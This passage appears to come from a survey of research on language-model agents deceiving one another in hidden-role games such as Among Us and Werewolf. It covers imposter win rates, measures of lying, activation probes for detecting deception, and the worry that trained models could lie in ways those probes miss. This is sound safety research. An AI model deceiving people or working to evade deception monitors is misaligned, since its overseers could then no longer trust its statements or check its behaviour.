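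MaKTO also faced stronger players, 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. It controlled one whole side while people played the other, and it won 12 of 20 games. A team with an even chance in every game would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time, and the result is consistent with a true win rate of about 39% to 78%. So MaKTO could compete with these players, but 20 games can't show whether it was better or worse than them. It won five of its ten games as crew and seven of its ten as imposters, but that is too few games to compare the sides. In 30 further games with mixed teams, it won 62%, while the people averaged 54%, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

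The people also had to say whether each other player was human or AI. They correctly identified GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time, the imitation-only model 53.0% of the time, and MaKTO 48.9% of the time, so most of the drop from GPT-4o to MaKTO came from imitating the experts. The 48.9% figure doesn't establish that people were guessing, because the paper doesn't report how often they mistook real people for AI. If they did so only 10% of the time, then calling MaKTO an AI about half the time would mean that they could often tell.

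Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran 80 five-player games, each with one person and four AI players of various kinds. People won 45% of the time, LSPO 43%, and a plain prompted model 20%. The researchers did not separate these results by side, so we can't tell from them whether LSPO was good at deceiving people.

### What each approach gives up

Separating strategy from words takes little compute and keeps the language natural. The strategic agent's language model never changes, so it can't start producing nonsense, as models have in other training runs, but it also never learns to argue better. LSPO addresses this by retraining the model, but it treats every speech in a cluster as the same move. If a careful accusation and a clumsy one fall into the same cluster, the solver can't select the careful one over the other.

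MaKTO can improve the wording itself, but it depends heavily on people, needing over 1,000 hours of annotated play and a designer's list of good and bad moves. It may also never discover a strategy that the list marks as bad. For example, the list marks it as bad for the Witch, a crew member with one healing potion, to save nobody on the first night, though this might sometimes be wise. However, labelling steps individually gave an average win rate of 55%, compared with 46% when every step was labelled by whether the team won, which fits the difficulty of learning from wins and losses alone.

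It is less clear whether these methods help imposters as much as crew. The table compares win rates before and after training in three cases where researchers tested both sides against a familiar opponent and a new one. The third case is CaM-Wolf's own player, which learned to name the hidden roles and cite evidence that affected its conclusion.

| Training | Opponent | Crew | Imposters |
|---|---|---|---|
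| He and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B (familiar) | 44% to 61% | 52% to 74% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 41% to 57% | 37.5% to 37.5% |
| LSPO, as rebuilt for CaM-Wolf | Qwen2.5-72B (familiar) | 24% to 34% | 76% to 82% |
| | GPT-4o (new) | 18% to 24% | 70% to 72% |
| CaM-Wolf | Qwen2.5-72B (familiar) | 24% to 52% | 76% to 88% |
| | GPT-4o (new) | 18% to 38% | 70% to 82% |

The crew kept more than half of its gain against the new opponent in all three cases. The crew that Zhang and colleagues trained also won at least 72% of its games against each of nine models, though they didn't test imposters in the same way. The imposters kept their whole gain in one case and little or none in the other two. The strategic agent's imposters, however, did well among people.

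One possible explanation is that the crew's evidence depends less on who the opponents are. A contradiction or a suspicious vote means much the same whichever model produced it, but a lie has to suit the players who hear it. MaKTO's results against GPT-4o are compatible with this. After the second stage of training, MaKTO's crew voted more accurately (73%, up from 66%) and its Witch poisoned an imposter in 72% of games, up from 48%. When MaKTO played the imposters, GPT-4o's Witch poisoned crew members more often (48%, up from 32%), but GPT-4o's Seer and Guard were misled only slightly more than before, if at all.

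The evidence is still thin, because He and colleagues used only one new opponent and each CaM-Wolf figure comes from 50 games. A better test would pit the same trained imposters against many unfamiliar crews, some weaker than the training opponent and some stronger. If the imposters' gains disappeared even against the weaker crews, the cause would be what the imposters had learned, not the skill of the new crews.

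## How do language-model imposters lie, and does it help them win?

Researchers can also study lying without training a model on the game. They tell an ordinary language model that it is the imposter, explain the rules and record its messages and actions. These records can show what form the lies take and whether imposters that lie more also win more, but not how training produces lying, because whatever the model learned about lying, it learned before the study began. The instructions may also tell the model to lie. Yuan and colleagues, for example, told their imposters to describe a route, claim to have been doing tasks and leave out selected details.

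### Vague talk or plain lies

Milkowski and Weninger had the language model Llama 3.2 play every character in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, with four to eight players. At each meeting, every surviving player had three turns to speak before the vote. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the statements by type of deception. It classified 91.2% as equivocation, 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. As a check, two people labelled 50 statements. Their labels matched on 73% of them, and Gemini's matched the human labels on 86%.

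The 91.2% figure for equivocation may mostly reflect how rarely Llama 3.2 asserted anything. Gemini also sorted the statements by purpose and classified 98% as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A suggestion can't be true or false, but the paper's list of labels has no category for an honest statement, and Gemini applied the same labels to crew members. A classifier that has to call a suggestion some kind of deception will probably choose equivocation. This explanation is simpler than the one Milkowski and Weninger suggest, which is that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague.

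Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found almost the opposite. They built a version of Among Us in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, with six crew members and two imposters, all played by models that can read images as well as text. A judge model that was given everyone's role searched the game records for 23 kinds of deceptive act by imposters, 12 of them spoken. In 192 games it found about 4,500 spoken deceptive acts, of which 92% were false statements, 7% concealment and 1% equivocation.

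Ahn and colleagues suggest that imposters who can mislead by moving around have less need to hedge. That could explain why they hedged less, but not why nearly everything deceptive they said counted as false, which probably has more to do with how the paper defines a false statement. The most common spoken act, with 1,610 cases, was accusing an innocent player, which Sarkar and colleagues' trained imposters also did. Ahn and colleagues count these accusations as false because an imposter knows the player is innocent. They also count an imposter's agreement with its partner as false (another 811 cases). False alibis and invented sightings, which are closer to what most people would call lies, make up only 24% of the spoken acts.

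The Minecraft study counts vague, noncommittal talk as concealment, while the Llama 3.2 study counts it as equivocation. Counting all of it as equivocation would raise equivocation's share in the Minecraft games to only 8%, so the models themselves must account for some of the difference between the studies. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, which played the 192 Minecraft games, seem to have made many more definite claims than Llama 3.2 did.

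### Asking the speaker

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had speakers label their own deception, rather than having a judge guess what they meant. In its eight-player Werewolf games, each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it had left something out, distorted something true, diverted attention or made something up. The other players recorded whether they thought the statement was deceptive.

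The werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), but the ordinary villagers, who had no secret to protect, also labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. A Seer who waits a day before announcing a result also withholds information, but to help the crew. A self-label therefore shows that the model thought it was being strategic, but not that it was trying to mislead the crew about who the werewolves are. Asking the models about deception after every statement may also have changed how they played.

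The paper's totals are inconsistent. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolves' turns, but the counts by role cover only 324 statements, and a breakdown by type of deception covers 710, of which 40% were deceptive. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often the werewolves lied. The comparison between roles is more useful because it comes from a single set of counts, though a small one.

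The listeners' labels did not separate the two sides well either. Listeners called 60% of the werewolves' statements deceptive, along with 50% of the villagers' and about 60% of those by the Seer and the Doctor. According to the published counts, a listener's label matched the speaker's own label 57% of the time. A listener who called every statement deceptive would have matched 72% of the time.

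Agarwal and colleagues also report that listeners flagged 58% of omissions, 51% of statements that the speaker considered honest and 40% of fabrications, although there were just 28 fabrications. These figures contradict their statement that listeners noticed fabrications more reliably than omissions.

### Checking the record

Yuan and colleagues checked both the imposters' and the crew's statements against the game's log rather than relying on anyone's opinion. GPT-5.5 first extracted claims about where somebody was, whom the speaker saw, what somebody was doing, or whom the speaker suspected or defended. Each claim included a phrase about time, such as "when I found the body", which the program converted into a range of steps.

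Ordinary code then checks the claims. If Red claims to have been in Medbay at the start, the program looks up Red's position during the first steps. If Red claims to have seen Green there, it checks whether the two could see each other. It can label a claim true, false, right about the activity but wrong about the room, true for only part of the time claimed, or impossible to check.

By this measure, 22.1% of the imposters' checkable claims were false, while the crew's error rate for places and sightings was 15.1%. If imposters make honest mistakes at the same rate as the crew, about two-thirds of their false claims could be mistakes rather than lies. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different kinds of claim.

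The measured rate of false claims depends on which model extracts the claims, even when they are checked against a game log. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to re-extract the claims from 30 games that GPT-5.5 had played against itself. The share of claims that were false rose from 20.5% to 30.0% for imposters and from 12.4% to 21.4% for the crew. The gap between the two sides hardly changed, going from 8.1 to 8.6 percentage points, so it is a better guide to lying than either rate alone.

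Yuan and colleagues call the imposters' lies crude because almost none were near misses, such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there briefly. They count Red's claim to have been in Medbay as plainly false if Red was in Electrical, even if no living player could disprove it. The result shows that the lies are easy to catch with a complete log, which the crew doesn't have.

One statement shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose Red walks from Medbay to Storage through Electrical and kills Blue there. At the meeting, Red says, "I went from Medbay to Storage. Green was acting strangely."

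| Measure | Probable result for Red's statement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own label, used by Agarwal and colleagues | One deceptive statement, by omission | Crew members call much of their own cautious speech deceptive |
| A judge model choosing a type of deception, used by Milkowski and Weninger | One equivocation | The list of labels has no place for honest statements |
| A judge model that knows the roles, used by Ahn and colleagues | Two false statements, an alibi and an accusation | Accusing anyone innocent counts as a lie |
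| The game's log, used by Yuan and colleagues | A true claim about the route and a separately assessed suspicion | Omissions pass as true, and mistakes look like lies |

Red leaves out the one room that matters, so most people would call the statement deceptive. But the route would probably still match the log, because Red did visit Medbay and then Storage. To count such lies, a researcher needs both the log and some judgement about what the speaker should have mentioned.

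### How werewolves word their statements

Researchers can study how imposters word their speech without deciding which statements are lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,394 statements by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, using 150 12-player games of Chinese Werewolf involving 12 models. The analysis left out special roles such as the Seer, whose duties give them different things to talk about.

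A program counted words from 12 categories in each statement, and the analysis adjusted for the model and the statement's length. Werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty, in each case about 0.07 more per 100 words, or roughly one extra word in every 1,400. They also referred to other players more often and used fewer aggressive words.

They also seemed more emotional, but this depended almost entirely on the word *tai*, meaning "too". One werewolf, for instance, used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a comment on the evidence and reveals little about the speaker's feelings. When Cui and colleagues removed the word from their list, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002.

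Three human readers also rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3 without knowing who had made them. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves too much, 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy and 0.26 higher for talking about themselves. They also scored 0.19 higher for emotion, but these ratings were only weakly related to the word count.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the role itself changes a model's wording. They took 200 points at which a villager had been about to speak and asked each of six models to write the next statement twice, once as a villager and once as a werewolf who wanted to sound like a villager. The werewolf versions contained 0.16 more expressions of certainty and 0.10 more hedges per 100 words. In theory, an imposter should speak exactly as a crew member would, but these models' wording differed slightly even when they were told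 to sound like villagers.

The differences are large enough to help other models identify werewolves. Given one statement and a few labelled examples, five judge models told werewolves from villagers with 61% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true, so they found signs of playing a werewolf, not necessarily of lying, because a werewolf can say true things in the same style.

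Weaker models sometimes revealed that they were imposters. In one Minecraft game, another player claimed that James was dead. Qwen3.5-9B, playing James, replied, "I am James, I am the Imposter", and said it was standing right there. In other games, the same model said that it was pretending to work on a mission or had been trying to coordinate an alibi with its partner.

### Deceiving without words

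The Minecraft players can also mislead one another by where they go and what they do. The rules resemble those of the five-player game, but each crew member has three tasks, called missions, and can keep working on them after dying. The imposters also win if the game lasts 200 steps.

Ahn and colleagues gave the players a text description of the map with everyone's last known position, because the models could barely play from images alone. In ten games where the imposters relied only on their own view, they killed nobody. Imposters also wrote a private note explaining the purpose of each action, and the judge could read these notes. The judge's agreement with the human annotators was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 among the annotators themselves.

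The table lists the 11 kinds of non-verbal deception. The last two columns give the correlation between how often the imposters used each kind in a game and whether they won. The first of these covers the 192 games played by two models. The second covers 576 games in which six models, the three best and three worst of 12, played the imposters. Correlations closer to zero than about 0.14 in the first or 0.08 in the second could easily be chance.

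| What the imposter does | Cases in 192 games | Correlation with winning, 192 games | Correlation with winning, 576 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends to do a task | 2,194 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Follows a victim before killing | 1,803 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Wanders about like a crew member | 965 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Checks for witnesses before killing | 618 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Moves together with its partner | 374 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
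| Leaves the scene after killing | 352 | +0.41 | +0.37 |
| Finds a body and does not report it | 187 | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Leaves the scene of its partner's killing | 124 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Reports its own or its partner's victim | 48 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Calls a meeting to cause confusion | 25 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Sacrifices its partner | 1 | −0.07 | +0.03 |

Behaviour around a killing correlates most strongly with winning. Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than speech does, though one of these behaviours, following a victim, may not mislead anyone. Killing is also the main way for imposters to win, and every killing gives them another chance to check for witnesses and run away. An imposter who kills four times will do both more often than one who kills once, and will also win more often, even if neither precaution helps.

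Ahn and colleagues accept that some of these acts may simply be good play. A fairer test would compare individual killings to see whether the crew was less likely to eject an imposter who had checked for witnesses before killing.

The results for fake tasks are less consistent. The three best imposter models pretended to do 12.6 tasks per game, compared with 1.9 for the three worst, but most of that difference came from two closely related Gemini models. An imposter can also do well without faking many tasks. Kimi-K2.5, the second-best imposter, faked only 3.8 per game and relied more on false statements, yet it won 67% of its games.

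An imposter can lose by being too cautious. When Ahn and colleagues made GPT-5-mini reason for longer before acting, its win rate as an imposter fell from 58% to 21%, with 24 games in each condition. It kept postponing kills until nobody could see, while the crew completed its missions. Some of the small networks in *Hidden Agenda* also learned to wait for isolated victims, but in that game dead crew members couldn't help finish the work.

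### Whether lying pays

Milkowski and Weninger found no sign that lying helped imposters win. The number of false statements, concealments or equivocations in a game did not predict who won. The crew did worse when there were more imposters and better when it ejected more players, while how much the players talked made little difference.

They did find more deception in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57 for equivocation, and they interpret this as imposters becoming more evasive under pressure. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, so players make more statements of every kind. The share of imposters' statements that asserted a fact doesn't depend on the length of the game, and it gives less support to this interpretation. It was 1.7% overall and 1.2% before an ejection, but it should have been higher before an ejection if suspicion made imposters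 defend themselves with alibis and denials.

In the Minecraft games, only some kinds of false statement correlated with winning. The correlation for accusing an innocent player was +0.16 in the first set of games and +0.11 in the second, compared with +0.18 and +0.14 for supporting a partner, and +0.21 and +0.13 for turning a target's own words against it. False alibis and invented sightings had correlations close to zero in both sets. Attacking somebody else may therefore be more useful than defending oneself, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that an accusation makes its target look guiltier and the accuser more innocent. However, survival could partly explain the correlation for accusations, because an imposter who survives more meetings has more chances to accuse people.

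The rules help explain why speech seems to matter so little there. The crew won 105 of 192 games, 98 by completing missions and only seven by voting out both imposters. An imposter gained little from persuading a crew that rarely voted correctly, and much more from killing quickly. In Werewolf, which has no missions, the crew can win only by voting, so a convincing lie should help more.

Cui and colleagues found that in Werewolf, statements by werewolves who went on to win contained fewer words of uncertainty and fewer aggressive words than statements by those who lost. Confident, calm speech may have helped the winners. But a werewolf already under suspicion has more reason to hedge and respond aggressively, so being close to losing could also have led to the different wording.

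Yuan and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. The crew ejected the imposter after 75% of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie. Yuan and colleagues give no figure for meetings without such a lie, so we can't tell whether lying made ejection more or less likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32% of its games as imposter and made the most false claims, while Claude Opus 4.7 won 13% and made the fewest. But Gemini also took 71% of its opportunities to kill, compared with 59% for Claude, which could explain its higher win rate even if lying didn't help.

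General ability also complicates comparisons between models, because a model that understands the game well may win more often as imposter even if it lies no better than the others. Across 12 models, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between win rates as imposter and as crew, although Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had seen different models excel at each role in their text-based Among Us sandbox.

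Comparing the win rates of imposters who lie and imposters who don't can also mislead, because imposters may lie mostly when they are already suspected. Suppose an unsuspected imposter wins 70% of the time and has no need to lie, while a suspected imposter wins 30% of the time if it lies and 10% if it doesn't. Lying triples a suspected imposter's chances of winning. But if only suspected imposters lie, liars will win 30% of their games and unsuspected imposters 70%, so a researcher who looked only at win rates would conclude that lying hurts.

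None of the five studies reports an experiment that isolates the effect of a lie. Researchers could do this by stopping a game just before the imposter speaks and continuing it many times from that point. The imposter would tell its lie in half of the continuations and say something true or neutral in the rest. If the lie helped, the imposter would receive fewer votes and win more often in the continuations where it lied. Zhang and colleagues' Avalon test, in which players voted before and after reading a single message, comes closest, but it measured persuasion whether or not the message was true.

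## Can the lies be caught, by other players or by reading the network?

An imposter's win rate depends on how well the crew detects lies as well as how well the imposter tells them. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated language models separately as imposters and as crew. They then looked for lies without relying on the other players, by examining the activity inside the network that wrote the messages.

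### A rating for each side

Their text-based version of Among Us has five crew members and two imposters on a map of 14 rooms, with three rounds of discussion before each vote. Imposters can also move between rooms through vents, and they win if they survive for 50 steps.

On every turn, the model summarises what has happened, writes out a plan and picks an action. The researchers gave it the rules but no sample lies or personality to imitate. The prompt doesn't tell imposters to lie, but it advises them to choose their words carefully because everyone will vote on who the imposter is.

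The ratings use Elo, a system best known from chess. Every model starts with 1500 points as imposter and 1500 as crew. If an imposter has a rating of $R_i$ and the crew's average is $R_c$, the imposter's expected chance of winning is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}.$$

After the game, the imposter's rating changes by $32(S-E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the imposter's expected chance of winning. Against a crew with an average rating of 1500, an imposter rated 1500 has a 50% chance, so it gains 16 points for a win. One rated 1700 has a 76% chance, so it gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss. Crew ratings change similarly. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call the imposter rating "Deception Elo" and the crew rating "Detection Elo".

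Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, choosing a model at random for each of the seven seats. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason better, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher imposter ratings than the others, but their crew ratings were little better than those of smaller models without such training. Newer models also had higher imposter ratings, but not higher crew ratings. The researchers conclude that AI progress is improving deception more than detection.

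The ratings may exaggerate the difference, because a strong model affects the result more as one of two imposters than as one of five crew members. Even if it were equally good at both roles, its imposter rating would be further above average than its crew rating. The models also differed in size, age and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how much the imposter rating reflects skill at deception, since an imposter can win by killing quickly. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) checked this with 21 models in more than 8,700 games of Among Us. The players reported their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so Mirakhor could measure detection and deception separately from winning. When different models played each other, crew ratings correlated at 0.81 with skill at detection, but imposter ratings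 correlated at only 0.22 with skill at deception and 0.47 with survival. Two other rating systems gave the same pattern.

This comparison covers 20 models, so a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.6. The models may also have been too similar in deceptive skill for any rating to separate them. In games against copies of itself, every model scored below zero on Mirakhor's measure of deception, and many were close to zero. Still, among the open-weight models, larger ones were better at detecting but not at deceiving, which is nearly the opposite of the trend Golechha and Garriga-Alonso inferred from their ratings. Their conclusion remains doubtful until somebody measures deception the same way for models with and without reinforcement learning.

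How well a crew catches imposters depends partly on how it organises its discussion. In Mirakhor's games, each meeting is a debate with set stages. When Mirakhor removed the stages, the accuracy of the crew's ejections fell by 21.6 percentage points.

### Building a probe

Even a crew trained to predict roles, like Zhang and colleagues', can judge players only by what they say and do. A probe is a simple classifier that uses information no player has. Its input is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every token it processes. If these numbers differ consistently between honest and dishonest text, the probe can learn to tell the two apart.

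Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built probes for Phi-4, a language model with 40 layers, as follows:

1. They collected contrasting examples. In one set, the model sees the same factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be dishonest.
2. They ran the model on each example and recorded the 5,120 numbers from layer 20 for each of the last ten tokens.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to these numbers, using 80% of the examples and keeping the rest for testing.
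4. They applied the fitted probe, unchanged, to text from the game.

For the recorded numbers $h$, the probe gives a probability of dishonesty

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the values that the fitting chooses. Suppose that each token had only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that the fit gave $w\cdot h+b=2h_1-h_2-1$. The dividing line is then $2h_1-h_2=1$. A token at (1.5, 0.5) falls on the dishonest side with a probability of 82%, and one at (0.5, 1) falls on the honest side with 27%. With 5,120 numbers the principle is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface in many dimensions.

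The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen true statement, counting ties as half. A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks statements, so anyone using the probe would still have to choose a score above which to flag a statement as a lie, and accept some false alarms.

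A probe trained on RepEng, a set of contrasting examples from earlier research, scored 0.94 for detecting lying and 0.99 for detecting deception in Among Us. Probes also scored above 0.95 for deception when applied only to the imposter's statement, without its written reasoning. These results are impressive because the training examples had nothing to do with the game.

These results don't show that the probe had found the one place where the network represents dishonesty. Probes trained on smaller samples worked about equally well, but their values of $w$ pointed in different directions. With thousands of numbers available, many different boundaries can separate the same two groups.

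The probes also failed on true and false answers to trivia questions, which came with no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model wasn't trying to deceive in those cases. When they gave it the start of a false answer, it often finished truthfully. After "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will get", it wrote "tired and sore" rather than completing the myth that they get stuck. The probes therefore respond to more than whether a sentence is false, perhaps to an intention to deceive or just to an instruction to be dishonest.

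### Lying, or being the imposter

GPT-4o-mini produced the labels behind the scores by rating every step of the game from 1 to 10 for lying and deception. It saw the player's role, private reasoning and action. *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, the researchers' post about an earlier version of the work, says that the deception label was almost identical to the imposter role. So the score of 0.99 mainly shows that the probe can tell imposters from crew, and each player's prompt already stated its role.

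The lying label is better, because imposters sometimes tell the truth, but a probe that recognised only roles could still do well on it. Suppose that two imposters and five crew members speak equally often, the crew never lies, and imposters lie in two-thirds of their statements. A probe that gave every imposter statement the same high score and every crew statement the same low score could not tell an imposter's lies from its true statements, but it would have an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the reported figure.

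The actual probe may still have detected more than roles. In a sample turn by an imposter, its scores rose as the text moved from the instructions to the plan and the action. But it also gave high scores to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". One reader of the post suggested calling the roles "role a" and "role b" and replacing "kill" with "tag out", and the researchers said they were working on it. Neutral names would show whether the probe depends on particular words, but the probe could still be detecting which role the model was playing.

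The same problem affects their test of sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another model writes a description of each feature. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took ten features of Llama-3.3-70B that differed between honest and dishonest answers, and tested whether each could be used to distinguish imposters from crew.

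| Description of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features about honesty or factual answers | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

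The descriptions are a poor guide to how useful a feature is. Four features with relevant-sounding descriptions scored exactly 0.5, perhaps because they were never active during the game. The last feature was more active in crew members than in imposters, possibly because crew members discuss other players' deception.

The researchers also tried to make imposters more honest by *steering*, or artificially strengthening features. Small changes had no visible effect, while large ones made the model produce garbled text about its own honesty. They tried only some features and strengths by hand, so this is weak evidence that steering can't work. But the result shows that a feature can help detect imposters without being a practical way to control them.

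### Four kinds of statement

To separate lying from role, you need crew members who lie and imposters who tell the truth. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its 163,016 examples for training probes. Of these, 6,464 are statements from meetings in the Among Us sandbox, written by seven language models and divided equally into four groups.

| Speaker | Contains a knowing falsehood | Contains no knowing falsehood |
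|---|---|---|
| Imposter | 1,616 statements, all from ordinary play | 1,616 statements, 313 from ordinary play and 1,303 written under an added instruction to tell the truth or confess |
| Crew | 1,616 statements, all written under an added instruction to lie | 1,616 statements, all from ordinary play |

A probe that detects only the role would score 0.5 on this data, because half of each role's statements are false. Crew members rarely lie in ordinary play, so the researchers had the same model replay the situation with an instruction to make a particular false statement. They then deleted the instruction from the stored text so that a probe can't find it there.

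Hollinsworth and colleagues used the Among Us statements to train their probes, not as a separate test. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, they tested the probes on 5,000 held-out examples drawn from the whole collection. Probes that draw a single boundary, like those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, scored 0.925 on average. A small network that combines activity from several layers and many tokens scored 0.998. Among Us makes up only 4% of the collection, so these averages are weak evidence of how well the probes caught lies in the game. The difference between them suggests that a simple boundary misses some lies that a larger probe can detect.

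The added instructions leave another possible shortcut, because instructed statements may sound slightly different from ordinary ones. A large probe could label a crew member's statement false if it sounded instructed, and an imposter's statement false if it did not. A probe that recognised the style perfectly would score 0.95 on the Among Us data with this rule, without checking whether anything was true. Nobody has shown that the probes do this, and the researchers removed some other clues by matching the lengths of true and false statements.

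Their Werewolf data allows a cleaner comparison. It has the same four groups, with 1,673 statements in each, but all the statements by werewolves and their helpers come from ordinary play. If a probe could separate this side's false statements from its other statements, it could not be relying on the role or on added instructions. A researcher could train a probe without any Werewolf data and report its score on this comparison alone.

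Hollinsworth and colleagues also use a scoring method that should reduce the influence of the role. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the text and take the difference between the probe's scores when the answer is "Yes" and when it is "No". Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so if being the imposter adds 2 points to each, the difference doesn't change.

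All of these probes target false statements, which leaves out much of what imposters do. In one example labelled truthful, an imposter has just killed Red. It privately plans to give "a concise and misleading statement", then suggests that everyone discuss who was in which room. The researchers meant to exclude statements judged misleading but not false, but this one remained, so probes are trained to classify it as honest. If imposters mostly equivocate, as Milkowski and Weninger concluded, even a perfect detector of false statements would miss most of their deception.

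### What counts as a known lie

A detector's score is only as reliable as the labels used to test it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement qualifies only if the model believes it is false and makes it because of its effect on the listener.

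Hidden-role games make it easier than usual to tell what a model believes. If Red's own record lists a killing in Electrical, then "I was never in Electrical" contradicts something Red has just read. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this kind of evidence to judge belief. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their whole collection are wrong, but they measured this against the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5. The figure therefore shows how well the labels match a careful reading of the text rather than what the speaker believed.

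An agent's false statement may not be a lie, even in a simple game. In a sample turn from the Among Us sandbox, an imposter has moved through a vent to Electrical, but the memory it carries between turns still lists its location as Medbay. If it later told the crew that it had stayed in Medbay, it might be lying or repeating its own outdated note. Smith and colleagues warn more generally that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

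Establishing why the model said something is harder. Smith and colleagues compare several levels of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to think. They want a detector to catch only this last kind of deception, and a detector that works on learned habits may not work on it.

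Lies told on instruction may be easy for probes to catch. A model told to pretend to be dishonest may be playing a part, without trying to make anyone believe anything. The instruction is also likely to affect the model's internal activity, and a probe could learn to detect that effect. It would then miss a model that deceived people without being asked. The probes' failure on plain false answers fits this explanation. Their success in Among Us counts against it somewhat, because nobody explicitly told the imposters to lie, but telling a model that it is the imposter may have much the same effect.

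The four-way design answers part of this objection. A crew member's instructed lie and an imposter's ordinary lie have different causes, so a probe that detects both must use something they share. If the probe also gives low scores to imposters' ordinary true statements, that shared feature can't simply be the speaker's role.

The probe could still be detecting a contradiction between the statement and the text before it. In most of these examples, the probed model only read a statement that another model had written, so the probe may have learned what happens inside a network when it reads a false claim. A program that checks claims against the game's log, like the one Yuan and colleagues built, could catch many of the same lies without access to the network.

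Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that probes can detect more than a contradiction in the text. Two models denied having the same secret goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text showed which denial was false, yet a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It did less well with some other secret goals, scoring only 0.63 for one.

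None of this shows whether an imposter lies because of what the crew will believe. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose Red has killed Blue in Electrical. In one version of the game, Red knows Green saw it leave the room, and in the other, Red knows Green was far away. If Red claims to have been in Medbay only when Green was far away, the lie depends on what Green could know, but if Red makes the same claim in both versions, it looks more like a habit. A researcher could then test whether a probe works equally well on both kinds of lie.

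The imposters in these studies had learned to lie before they played, so the results may not carry over to imposters trained on the game itself. The reward in such training depends on the crew, which sees only words and actions, so it doesn't directly favour imposters that change their internal activity to avoid a probe. But after long training, a model could lie without the planning it once needed, and a probe trained to recognise that planning might then miss the lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso propose, as a next step, using reinforcement learning to train models to deceive and then studying them.

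## Does deception in these games tell us anything about deception outside them?

An imposter's lies could be connected to a model's behaviour outside the game in two ways. The lies might reveal a readiness to deceive that the model already has, or training as an imposter might create one. Either could be true without the other, and testing them requires different evidence.

### Playing a part

Poker players agree to a game that allows bluffing, so nobody takes a bluff as a sign that the player will cheat a friend the next day. The same could be said of a model that lies when it is assigned the role of werewolf. A werewolf who tells the truth will almost certainly lose, so the model may just be doing what the researchers asked.

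Smith and colleagues point out that a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. An imposter's false alibi would then be more like an actor's line than a lie, even if it misled the other players.

One reply is that the role sets only the goal, since in most of these games nobody tells the werewolf whom to blame, which alibi to invent or when to keep quiet. This shows that the model can work out how to mislead others. But poker players also choose their own bluffs, so it doesn't show that the model would deceive anyone outside the game. Better evidence would come from a situation where the rules allow honesty as a reasonable choice.

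The objection doesn't apply to the small networks in *Hidden Agenda*. They had never read a story about an imposter, so those that waited until a victim was alone were not acting out a familiar character. But these networks can only play that game, so we can't test how they would behave elsewhere.

### A game with an honest option

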